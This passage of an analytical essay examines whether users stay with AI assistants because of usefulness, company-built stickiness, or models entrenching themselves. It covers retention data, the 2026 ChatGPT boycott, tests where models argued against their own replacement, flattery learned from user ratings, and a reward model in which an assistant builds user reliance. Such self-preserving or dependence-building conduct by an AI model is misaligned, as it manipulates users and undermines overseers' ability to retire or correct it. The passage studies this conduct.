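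The apparent conflict between the card study and data from the bank PNC may be mostly a difference in wording. According to CBS News, PNC found that AI subscriptions were "getting stickier" and lasted seven months on average. If customers cancel at a steady rate, that average means only about 16% are left after a year, which is below the worst provider in the card study. PNC's average may include subscriptions that are still running, in which case the true share is higher.

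A cancelled payment also doesn't mean that the customer has left, since someone who stops paying for ChatGPT can keep using the free version with the same account and much of the same stored history. Nordqvist points out that the card records omit free users and company accounts, and that customers may come back or pay another way.

### Habit and lasting taste

Economists faced this problem long before AI. A shopper who bought a brand last month is more likely than others to buy it this month. The first purchase may have led to the second, because the shopper got used to the brand or stopped looking at alternatives. Economists call this state dependence. Or the shopper may have preferred the brand all along, and would buy it now regardless of last month's purchase. James Heckman, who worked on employment records around 1980, called this second pattern "spurious" state dependence, because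 the past choice predicts the present one without causing it. Similarly, a person who was out of work last year is more likely to be out of work this year, either because unemployment damaged their prospects or because their prospects were already poor.

Lock-in requires that using an assistant makes a person more likely to use it again, but a count of repeat customers also includes people who simply prefer that assistant. Suppose ChatGPT and Gemini are equally popular in two towns. In the first, half the people prefer each assistant, and each month everyone has a 90% chance of using their favourite, whatever they used the month before. In the second, nobody has a favourite, but each person has an 82% chance of repeating last month's choice. The first town's repeat rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, the same as the second's.

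Suppose a special offer gets everyone in both towns to use ChatGPT for one month. When it ends, the first town immediately returns to an even split. In the second, 82% still use ChatGPT a month later and about 70% the month after that. A temporary push has a lasting effect only where the earlier choice itself matters, which is why the experiment that paid people to try Bing was so informative about search engines.

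Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, separated state dependence from differences in taste among buyers of packaged goods. Shoppers still tended to repeat their last purchase after the researchers had allowed very flexibly for differences in taste, and slow drifts in taste didn't explain it either. Loyalty that grows out of consuming the product fitted the data better than the effort of searching or learning about quality. Since a grocery brand stores no data about its buyer and needs no migration, some inertia appears even where nobody has built anything to hold the customer. Finding real state dependence among ChatGPT's users would therefore not prove that OpenAI had engineered it.

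Measuring state dependence is also hard. Most records begin when people already have a brand, and the researcher can't see how they came to it. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019) showed in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* that the usual shortcuts for this problem give biased results even in fairly long records, and that the error in estimated state dependence can reach a factor of 2 to 2.5. AI is easier to study than most products in this respect, because the card data used by Egan and colleagues start in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT appeared, and so include people's first payments. But the data don't show what a person did with a free account before paying.

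Egan and colleagues infer from three patterns that switching costs are low for these customers. Retention is poor, switching rises when a company releases a major model, and although many customers pay for more than one service, fewer do so as the services come to offer the same things. They also use a statistical model of demand to separate a person's taste for AI in general from their taste for one provider, and find that the general taste is much larger. Someone who values an OpenAI product tends to value an Anthropic product too, and people treat the services as closer and closer substitutes. In the terms used here, these customers have a low switching cost and possibly a high shutdown cost.

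That is the best evidence so far against strong lock-in to one company, but it covers only a narrow group. Nearly all the payers had plans costing 30 dollars a month or less, and they may compare products more carefully than people who never pay. The result also depends on the leading models being about equally good. Egan and colleagues expect providers to have little power over prices unless one pulls clearly ahead.

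Card data could also reveal stickiness that comes from simply forgetting to cancel. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, found that cancellations from ten subscription services were much higher in months when customers' cards were replaced, for example because they had expired. A replaced card forces the customer to renew actively. The researchers estimated that inertia of this kind roughly doubles sellers' revenue from a given group of initial subscribers.

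Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for AI subscriptions, although Egan and colleagues' records identify both the card and the consumer. If many ChatGPT subscribers cancelled when their cards expired, it would be hard to attribute the result to usefulness, or to the model's persuasion, since people who have forgotten a subscription are not being talked into keeping it.

### What people in the June 2026 survey use

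Most users don't pay, so surveys have to cover them. Zou also asked people which assistants they had used in the past month. Dividing the share who give an assistant most of their tasks by the share who had used it that month gives a rough idea of how often use turns into reliance.

| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Main users for every 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 58% | 68 |
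| Gemini | 77% | 25% | 33 |
| Claude | 34% | 7% | 21 |
| Copilot | 35% | 4% | 12 |
| Grok | 20% | 2% | 9 |
| Meta AI | 21% | 0.6% | 3 |

Copilot and Meta AI come with software people already have, and people try them without making them their main choice. The survey results are therefore consistent with Microsoft's early experience that bundling gets a product to people more easily than it gets them to rely on it. Copilot does better at work, where its share is about double its share of personal tasks, and employers or schools provide 72% of its paid plans.

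ChatGPT's 68 is harder to interpret. ChatGPT was the first of these products that most people encountered, so its users have had the longest time to build up habits and stored history. They may also like it best. A survey taken on one date can't separate these explanations. Zou acknowledges this and leaves open how much of people's choice comes from the fit between task and assistant and how much from habit.

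Four in five users had tried a second assistant. The 43% who split their tasks between assistants may do so less deliberately than Zou's wording suggests, because the figure includes anyone who named a different main assistant for at least two of six kinds of task. An office worker who uses Copilot because her employer installed it, and ChatGPT at home out of habit, would count as splitting her tasks on purpose.

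Some of the answers support usefulness as the explanation. Claude is the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, compared with 7% of users overall, which is hard to explain by general inertia. People who mainly use Claude were also the most likely to say that it suited their needs (4.0 out of 5) and the least likely to cite habit, though they still gave habit 3.3 out of 5, and people may not be good judges of their own habits.

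Trust in Claude raises the same difficulty as Heckman's unemployed workers. Among Claude's users, 76% rank it among the three assistants they trust most, compared with 41% of people who know of it but don't use it. Using Claude may have made people trust it, or people who already trusted it may have been the ones to try it. Zou suggests following people over time to find out.

The reasons people give for choosing an assistant can also mislead. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), another user survey, ChatGPT's users rated its interface and its fit with their work as more important than better answers. A pleasant interface makes an assistant more useful. A good fit with users' work may also be a sign of usefulness, or it may exist because they have arranged their work around ChatGPT over time.

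Zou works for Profound, a company that sells data on how brands appear in AI answers. Its customers have more to track if people use several assistants, so the company stands to benefit slightly from the finding that they do. The participants came from Prolific, an online panel of paid survey-takers, and are probably quicker than most people to try new software.

### The cancellations of spring 2026

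A boycott comes closer to a test, because it gives many people a reason to leave on the same day. On 28 February 2026, the day after the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the military. Angry users posted pictures of deleted apps and cancelled subscriptions. The boycott campaign, called QuitGPT, had already started in early February.

The most widely repeated figure, from the research firm Sensor Tower, was a 295% jump in uninstalls. Lee (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that this compares uninstalls of ChatGPT's American app on that Saturday with those on the Friday. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) Uninstalls almost quadrupled, but the figure doesn't measure the share of users who left. If one user in 2,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day, four times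 as many is one in 500.

The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less. Daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, but they were only 2% below the previous week's level, so most of the drop was probably the usual weekend lull. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on the Monday.

Claude gained a lot from a small base. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that it reached first place in American app downloads on the Saturday. That appears to refer to Apple's App Store chart, because Lee gives Monday 2 March as the first day Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT. Claude's daily users in the United States grew by 12%, 5% and 8% on three successive days, or 27% in total. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's, so even if all the new daily users had come from ChatGPT,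 they would have been about half of one percent of its audience. That share could be somewhat higher, since the factor of 60 seems to be worldwide and Claude may be relatively stronger in America.

The campaign's own totals are larger but less reliable. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* repeats a claim from the organisers' website that over 700,000 people had pledged to cancel a paid subscription, but warns that nobody has checked it. By 5 March the campaign claimed more than 1.5 million pledges to delete the app, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026), which puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million. If everyone kept their pledge, about 0.17% of those users would delete the app.

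The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* considers a larger loss, of 10 million users. If 5% of them paid 20 dollars a month, OpenAI would lose 10 million dollars a month, or 120 million a year. The post puts this at 0.33% of an annual revenue target of about 30 billion dollars, but the correct figure is 0.4%. The difference doesn't change its conclusion that OpenAI would barely notice.

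ChatGPT was already losing ground before the anger over the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported in early February that ChatGPT's web traffic fell by 5.6% in December while Gemini's rose by 28%, so some of the people who left in March would have left anyway. Claude also kept gaining after news coverage faded. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026), using card data on some 28 million Americans, reported that Claude's paying customers grew by about 75% between January and June. These new customers may have added Claude without dropping ChatGPT. In April, Egan and colleagues still found 2.4% of consumers paying OpenAI and 0.5% paying Anthropic.

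The boycott does show that people who want to leave can. In the switching-cost rule, a political objection adds to what the user gains by moving, and for those who left, that gain exceeded the switching cost. But Anthropic had just lowered that cost by releasing its memory import tool, so the effects of anger and easier export can't be separated in these figures.

The people who stayed provide much less evidence. Some may have felt trapped by years of stored conversations, while others liked ChatGPT, agreed with the deal or never heard about it. The number leaving would be small whether leaving was hard or most users didn't want to go. Someone who deleted the phone app could also have kept using ChatGPT in a web browser.

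### Five interventions and what they would show

An intervention is informative if the explanations predict different results. The table lists five interventions and their results so far. It counts only planned retention as entrenchment, not binding habits.

| Intervention | Engineered stickiness | Model entrenchment | Usefulness | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company makes it easy to export everything | More people leave, above all those with long histories | The model hands over less than the user asked for, or argues against leaving | Few extra people leave | Partly tried. Import tools arrived in spring 2026, but nobody has published departures before and after |
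| The company drops ratings and return visits from training and release decisions | Flattery and clinging fade, and people come back less | Both persist, especially when the model's future is in question | People come back about as often | Partly tried. GPT-5 flattered less, and a manager later told staff that it wasn't connecting with users. No published test changed only the reward |
| People run an open-weight model with no company behind it | They leave sooner than people who use the same model in a company's app | They stay, and the model resists when they mention a replacement | They stay as long as it does the job | Not tried. Such models scored high for simulated friendship, but without real users |
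| A company tries to retire a model | Users follow the company to the successor with their history | The model enlists users against its retirement | Users object where the successor does their tasks worse | Tried with GPT-4o. Users objected mostly to losing a relationship, a style or good answers. Wu has no category for pleas from the model |
| Someone tells a model that it will be replaced | No change, or praise for the company's next model | Outputs that bind users increase | No change | Tried in written scenarios, where many models argued for their own side. Not tried with users who could become attached |

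The export row best separates stickiness from usefulness, and companies already have the data to fill it in. They know how many customers exported their history and how many of those customers then became inactive. A company could also offer the complete export to a random tenth of its users and compare how many people leave in each group, though it has little reason to publish the result.

Only the retirement row has a full-scale result, and it fits none of the columns neatly, because the users who protested were attached to one version but angry with the company. Wu's data are also limited to what users demanded, such as continued access, an explanation or more time to finish their work and migrate. Users who only announced that they were cancelling or moving elsewhere did not count as making a claim, so the study doesn't show how many people left.

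For the open-weight row, researchers could put the same model on two websites, one with memory, reminders and a subscription, and the other with only a text box. If people stayed longer on the first, its features would be the cause, though researchers would still have to ask whether memory made it harder to leave or just made the site more useful. If people stayed equally long on both, the features would matter little, and the model's outputs would deserve a closer look.

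The last row bears most directly on agency, and it would be easy to fill. Researchers could prepare 1,000 long conversations between a model and simulated users who rely on it. In half of them, the model's instructions would mention that the company is about to replace the model with a newer version. In the other half, they would mention that the company is about to replace its billing software. Graders who didn't know which instructions the model had received would then count the replies that plead, exaggerate the trouble of switching or play on the user's guilt.

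If such replies appeared in 4% of the conversations about billing and 9% of those about the model, the gap would be about three times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. In a third group of conversations, the replacement could be a competitor's model, because keeping users from switching to a rival would benefit both the company and the model. A model that recognised the conversations as a test might behave better than usual, and simulated users can't become dependent, so a clean result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

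### The argument from simplicity

Because most of the table is empty, many people favor the simpler explanation, that developers engineer the lock-in. The companies have a motive to keep customers and have said so, and they can do it through memory, defaults and the choice of which version to release. Each kind of lock-in described so far, from preinstalled assistants to flattery, would occur even if the model had no goals of its own, so a careful person does not add the assumption that it has them.

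Simplicity is a good reason for the observer to set low starting odds for entrenchment. Those odds are all she has, because evidence that every explanation predicts equally well doesn't change them. Entrenchment requires three things to be true together. The model must be able to work out that users' dependence could protect it, have some goal that staying in service would help, and act on that goal in ordinary conversations. If she gives these steps chances of 50%, 20% and 10%, each assuming the previous steps hold, the probability of all three is 1%. The company's explanation doesn't require such a chain, because OpenAI clearly wants subscribers.

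Simplicity favours engineered stickiness less than people who use the argument tend to suppose, because usefulness is a simpler explanation. ChatGPT became the main assistant for most American users without being bundled with a phone or an office suite, and its paying customers leave fairly freely. The simplest explanation is that most of them stay because they like it, and the company's designs should be brought in only where usefulness fails to explain what happened. Usefulness doesn't explain, for example, why Microsoft showed the cheaper plan only to people who had started to cancel, or why subscribers to other services drop them when a card expires.

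Even if developer-engineered stickiness could explain all lock-in, it may not be the only cause. Any lock-in that memory, defaults and similar features didn't produce would be a reason to look for another cause, but nobody has measured how much lock-in exists or how much these features produce. Known incentives account for the kinds of lock-in people have observed, but haven't been shown to account for the full amount. Tests in which models argued against their own replacement are a further reason not to rule out another cause, though they may show only that a model plays the part it is given.

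The most important reply is that the conclusion is right about today's models but doesn't carry over to better ones, because the three chances in the observer's calculation depend on what a model can do and how its developer trained it. Suppose a later model is certain to work out that dependent users protect it, is twice as likely to have a goal that this would serve, and plans well enough over the long term to act on the goal half the time. The chances become 100%, 40% and 50%, and their product is 20%. The estimate would change even though users and companies haven't, and the observer has seen no new cases of lock-in.

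These numbers are invented, like the first set, and the middle one could go down. Developers may get better at training models that don't mind being replaced, in which case greater ability would be harmless. The reply therefore shows only that each new model has to be judged afresh, and that the companies' motives, which will be just as strong then, can't settle the question. It doesn't show that later models will entrench themselves.

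This reply is stronger when it names a result that would support it. For example, if a model made it harder for users to leave after learning about its successor, and its developer had never rewarded it for doing so, company incentives wouldn't explain the behavior. If the reply instead holds that a sufficiently clever model would leave no evidence, so the lack of evidence proves nothing, it predicts exactly what its rivals predict under every intervention, and no observation could make it more likely.

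## How company and model incentives strengthen or hide each other

The observer's probabilities for the three explanations had to add up to 100% because she was looking for the main reason people stay, but several causes can operate at once. A company can build a product to hold its users while training gives the model habits that also hold them, and each can make the other more effective. Someone who would leave an assistant that was either forgetful or cold may stay with one that is neither, and then it makes little sense to ask whether memory or warmth is the real cause.

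### A loop that needs no plan

A product that keeps its users brings in more money and more conversations, and its developer can use both to build the next version. Staff compare candidate versions and release the ones that people rate highly and return to. Model behaviors that win good ratings can then spread to conversations where nobody rewarded them, as Williams and colleagues showed with simulated users. Competitors also have reason to copy whatever makes a product sell.

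The loop would be harmless if people disliked answers that weakened their judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) checked this using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. The team, which included Anthropic staff, used software that summarises chats without showing anyone the raw text. They looked for answers that could distort a user's view of reality, make moral judgements for the user, or take over personal decisions, for example by scripting messages to a partner word for word. The most common severe problem was the potential for severe distortion of reality, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

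They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms received a thumbs-up more often than average. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more restrained answer. Someone who needs a script for every message has a strong reason to come back but is not necessarily locked in.

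Training uses more than raw ratings, so the team also tested a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the harmful kind of answer, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and had the scoring model pick the best. It picked harmful answers about as often as random selection would have, so a reward signal like this one neither creates the problem nor reduces it.

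A small example shows how dependence can grow when nobody intends it. Suppose a company builds five candidate versions for every update. They differ in benefit, meaning how much they help the user, and in dependence, meaning how hard they make it to leave. These differences are random and unrelated to each other, with a standard deviation of one point on each scale. The company scores each candidate by how many users return, and dependence affects the score half as much as benefit does:

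score = benefit + 0.5 × dependence

The company releases the candidate with the highest score. Nobody there measures dependence or wants more of it. The table shows the average update's effect, first when the candidates differ equally in benefit and dependence, and then when they hardly differ in benefit (a standard deviation of a quarter of a point).

| Average change per update | Candidates differ equally in both | Candidates hardly differ in benefit |
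|---|---|---|
| Benefit | +1.04 | +0.13 |
| Dependence | +0.52 | +1.04 |
| Score the company sees | +1.30 | +0.65 |
| Share of the score's rise due to dependence | 20% | 80% |

In the first case, ten updates make the product 10.4 points more useful and 5.2 points harder to leave, and users are probably pleased with it. In the second case, the company's scoring is the same, but dependence grows twice as fast because the candidates differ in little besides how much dependence they create. Egan and colleagues found that consumers increasingly treat the leading assistants as substitutes, so the second case may come to describe the market better.

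The company could stop the rise by measuring dependence and removing its effect from the score. In the first case it would lose little, since each update would add 1.16 points instead of 1.30. In the second case, each update would add 0.29 points instead of 0.65. The company therefore gives up the most by holding back when it competes with similar products, which is also when restraint is most needed.

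### Why memory can change what a model learns

A company may add memory because it helps users or because it makes them stay. Either way, memory can change which answers earn a model the most reward. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, shows this with a mathematical model of an assistant that can only give advice. The user follows the advice some fraction of the time, and that fraction grows with use. Oberman compares this to a driver who stops checking directions because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the route alone.

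In each round, the assistant can give the most useful answer or a slightly less useful one that builds reliance. Its reward is the user's approval. Approval depends partly on the answer and partly on reliance, because a user who has stopped second-guessing the assistant rates the same answer higher. In Oberman's example, an answer that builds reliance costs 0.1 points of approval at once and adds 0.01 points in every later round. Each later round counts 5% less than the one before, so over n later rounds the answer pays for itself when

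0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ) > 0.1

With 14 later rounds the left side is 0.097, and with 15 it is 0.102. The assistant therefore earns most by just answering if the software wipes its influence after every 15 rounds, but by building reliance first if the relationship lasts 16. Because the reward is identical in both cases, testing the reward or a single conversation would not reveal the difference.

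This is the clearest way a company's choice could strengthen a model's tendency to lock people in. However, Oberman calculates the best possible strategy, and real training may not find it. When Williams and colleagues tried to train a model for rewards over ten steps of conversation, training became unstable. Of Oberman's remedies, regular resets remove the incentive but also the continuity that users value, and a fixed limit on influence would block good advice along with bad. Neither would restore skills the user had already lost.

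### Learning from stories about earlier models

Text about one generation of AI becomes training material for the next. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Conversations posted by users and articles by journalists entered the training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The campaign to save GPT-4o has left a similar record, so Lopez expects later models to learn that such campaigns can work.

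A model can know about an event without imitating it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's choices depend on what it has read about AI. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI systems. They then had the models choose, in thousands of invented situations, between a cooperative action and a harmful one that would benefit the AI, such as by helping it avoid shutdown.

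| Text about AI in the training data | Harmful choices, situations the added stories covered | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about AI clearly affects models, but the added bad stories had much less effect than the good ones, and none outside the situations they described. After the further training that turns a model into an assistant, the model trained on the bad stories did slightly better than the one trained on ordinary text. The benefit of the good stories lasted. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the stories weren't about users saving a model.

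The added stories also made up about 1% of the training text, far more than the GPT-4o campaign could supply. If the 61,846 posts that Wu collected averaged 50 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), they would total about 3 million tokens, or 0.0006% of the 500 billion that Tice and colleagues used in the main stage of training. News reports and essays would add to that, but probably not enough to reach 1%. This last step of the loop is therefore possible but weak. It could also work in the other direction, if developers trained models on many accounts of AI systems that accepted replacement and helped with the handover.

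### Influence that looks like success

If a future model steered people into relying on it, the company would see more return visits, better ratings and fewer cancellations. Staff usually investigate bad numbers more eagerly than good ones, so the team responsible would probably get praise and a bigger budget. OpenAI withdrew the update that made ChatGPT flatter users within days because users ridiculed it in public, not because staff had spotted a problem in the company's figures.

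Sharma and colleagues' results show which harms user ratings can miss. Some people sent a message that Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Conversations in which people had acted against their own values in this way were rated positively much less often than average. But conversations in which people had adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory, were rated positively more often than average. Ratings reflect a harm once the user has noticed it, so a person who has become dependent without noticing would count as satisfied.

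Even researchers with the company's own data can struggle to tell what the model contributed. In the rated conversations, signs of potential harm increased during 2025, most sharply around June, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but the rise was gradual. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. They may also have sent fewer complaints as the models made fewer basic mistakes, which would leave emotional conversations as a larger share of the ratings. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these causes.

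### When talk of AI agency hides the company

The opposite mistake is to blame the model for something the company chose. A user who reads a touching farewell from ChatGPT may think about what the chatbot feels and never look at the memory settings that supplied the details. Some critics see the same distraction in politics. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), argues that the usual talk about AI gives it "a sense of agency and momentum", which makes its present course seem inevitable. It also argues that warnings about all-powerful AI advertise the products, attract investment and reduce policy to a choice between speeding up and slowing down. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* adds that the people who warn most loudly are building the systems they warn about, and that their warnings turn questions about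 corporate accountability into puzzles about consciousness and control.

The critics have a point that attention is limited. A parliamentary hearing on whether ChatGPT wants to survive leaves less time to ask why users can't export their saved memories. The AI Now chapter also calls today's models shallow, a claim that was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now, but the argument about attention doesn't depend on it.

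However, a speaker's motive doesn't show that the warning is false, and some warnings are more awkward for the company than others. A chief executive loses nothing by saying that some future AI may be dangerous, and may even gain from it. Anthropic is in a more awkward position when its own staff help to show that users reward Claude for taking over their decisions. Testing models for entrenchment also needn't draw attention away from the company. If a test found that a product made people dependent on it so that it wouldn't be replaced, the developer would have to explain why it had sold that product.

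Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different criticism in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that the best protection is to keep AI systems from gaining too much of it. They give developers and the firms that deploy AI the main responsibility for preventing accidents, and regard a company that controls almost every consumer device as a bigger problem than any accident. They expect markets to provide much of the incentive for safety, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Where companies can push the costs of poor safety onto others, Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to make the companies pay.

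Markets punish failures best when customers can see them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the self-driving car company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its rival Waymo. But a user's dependence on an AI assistant involves no visible failure like a crash, and the company profits from it, so the market rewards what Narayanan and Kapoor would want it to punish. They say that social media developed differently from cars and aviation, and AI assistants are more like social media in this respect.

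Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They note that some persuasion tests asked participants to give up at most a £20 bonus. If they are right, it would be hard for a model to talk anyone into a ruinous decision. But lock-in doesn't require such a decision, because users give up almost nothing each time they ask the assistant again, and doing so usually seems sensible.

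### Training that looks like a preference

The effects of commercial training can also look like a model's own preferences. Such training may explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a newer Gemini as its replacement more readily than it accepted Claude. Tice and colleagues' results make such answers even harder to interpret, because changing about 1% of a model's training text cut its choices in favour of its own position from 45% to 9%. An outsider can't infer from either figure what the model would do with real users.

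Some critics therefore blame the developer rather than the model. People at the company chose the reward signal, the retention metrics and which candidate to release, so a model that makes its users dependent is behaving as its training favoured. If the company then trains away only the outputs that embarrass it, such as a model's sad remarks about its own retirement, it may teach the model to hide them. On this view, developers should publish what they changed in the reward signal and what they trained a model not to write, at least whenever they retire one.

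The developer-engineered explanation is right about who had the power to choose, but it makes training sound more precise than it is. OpenAI chose its reward signals and still got flattery that it says it didn't intend. A developer can be responsible for a result it didn't design, and knowing what it wanted isn't enough to predict what the model will do. The fear of concealment is plausible, but Tice and colleagues' experiment supports it only indirectly. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, which suggests that suppression is at least the weaker method.

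### Who answers for dependence

Responsibility is clearest when a company builds the obstacle itself. If the Australian court finds that Microsoft misled subscribers by leaving the cheaper plan out of its emails, Microsoft will be responsible regardless of Copilot's incentives.

Dependence that emerges from training is harder to judge, because the company can say that it wanted a helpful model and couldn't have predicted that users would become dependent. That defence was stronger before April 2025. OpenAI has since explained how users' ratings made its model flattering, so any developer that trains on ratings can now foresee the danger, and only the developer can check the records for it. It would be fair to judge the company by what it could have foreseen and tested, without requiring proof that it meant to make users dependent.

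The user's consent doesn't remove this responsibility. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* argues that when an agent causes damage its user never approved, people should ask at what level the user gave permission, not who gave the agent too much authority, because the software seeks approval for single operations while the harm often arises from how they combine. Similarly, a user who relies on AI accepts every answer willingly, but nobody asks her whether she accepts that in a year she won't be able to write a difficult letter alone. The company can see the whole year in its records, while she mostly remembers the last few answers.

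If a model did lock people in so that it could survive, humans would still be responsible, because a court can't fine a model and the developer trained it, released it and collected the subscriptions. For open-weight models, the company that hosts the model and keeps the users' conversations would be better placed to notice the problem than a developer with no contact with those users. The remedy would still depend on the cause, since retraining the model wouldn't fix a misleading email, and a model that planned to keep its users wouldn't be stopped by a change to the price or the export tool.

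When people depend on AI because it is useful, there may be no wrongdoing. The duty to keep stopping possible then shifts to the organisations that rely on it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can have the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off but be unable to do so because it has no workable alternative. Backup systems, staff who still have the necessary expertise and a rehearsed changeover make stopping easier. A hospital that dismisses the last people who can schedule operations without AI has made that choice itself, even if its supplier encouraged it.

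### Dependence that nobody chose

Kulveit and colleagues describe what could happen if many organisations made that choice. Their scenario of gradual disempowerment doesn't require a scheming model or a sudden leap in ability. Governments and economies serve people partly because citizens vote and consumers choose, but also because these institutions need people's labour, taxes and cooperation. If AI does more of the work, that need weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which can listen less to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

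Kulveit and colleagues argue that one institution may not protect people by restraining another. If the state taxes AI companies and supports people who have lost their jobs, for example, people become dependent on the state just when it has less need of them. A company that had grown rich from AI could also spend money to influence the state.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reaches a similar result through competition. A firm that refuses to let AI guide its decisions falls behind firms that accept it. Once AI sets the pace, a firm needs more AI to keep up, and its staff lose the skills they would need to take back control. Shutting the systems down eventually becomes as unthinkable as shutting off the power grid. In this account, people lose control through small decisions, each of which saves time or money.

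Reliability can speed up lock-in, as *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) shows with a model of natural selection. Independence from AI protects people when AI fails, so selection favours it only while failures are common enough to make it worth maintaining. Suppose a firm pays 1 million dollars a year for a team that can do the work without AI, and a long AI outage without that team would cost it 20 million. If such outages happen once in ten years, the expected loss is 2 million a year and the team is worth keeping. If they happen once in a hundred years, the expected loss is 200,000 dollars a year, and a sensible manager would dismiss the team. As AI becomes more reliable, fewer people remain who could manage without it or judge whether it should be switched off.

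These arguments are mostly about shutdown cost. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic fits them fairly well, because the department replaced Claude with other AI models. The weakest part of Hendrycks and colleagues' argument is that it makes each step look forced. Governments already require banks to hold reserves that they might not choose to hold if they were only seeking profit, and could require hospitals to keep a trained backup team.

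Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one contain feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition, since people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. The boycott of ChatGPT in spring 2026 was a small example of such opposition, although it led many people to switch to Claude and few to stop using AI.

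The best reply to Jedlička is that people also organise in favour of dependence. The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o running showed the collective agency he describes. Kulveit and colleagues had predicted something like this, noting that some people already work to reduce the stigma of romantic relationships with AI. Jedlička allows for it too, since his list of social mechanisms includes attachment as well as resistance. Opposition may well interrupt the slide towards dependence, but it can't be relied on to do so.

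### When a company wants its model gone

The interests of a company and its model conflict most clearly when the company retires an old version to save money. Suppose the old version costs 1 million dollars a month to keep running and subscribers pay 20 dollars a month. Ignoring the cost of serving them, keeping the version is profitable only if retiring it would drive away more than 50,000 subscribers. Users' attachment can therefore protect a model, but only above a threshold, and the company can raise that threshold. If it gives the successor the same friendly manner and half of those who would have left decide to stay, the threshold doubles to 100,000 attached subscribers.

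OpenAI did something close to this when it made newer models warmer before retiring GPT-4o for the second time. The retirement suggests that OpenAI expected to lose few customers by then. The campaign to keep GPT-4o saved a style of conversation that OpenAI could go on selling, but not the model itself. If a model had cultivated users' attachment to stay in service, the company would still have retired it while keeping the benefit of that attachment.

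Long conversations can also put a model's behavior in conflict with the company's interests. A subscriber who pays a fixed fee brings in no more money by chatting longer, but every answer adds to the company's computing bill, so the ideal subscriber renews every month and doesn't write too much. A model that tends to prolong conversations would reduce profits unless the company also earned money from advertising, though a company watching the wrong metric could mistake the habit for success. When OpenAI's testers found version HH too eager to keep people talking, that habit may have been costing the company money while improving its usage figures.

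The company made the final decision in every retirement described here. Protest delayed GPT-4o's removal but didn't prevent it, and Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available by its own choice. A later model that learned from the whole record, not just from the week of the protests, would have little evidence that devoted users can keep a model running permanently.
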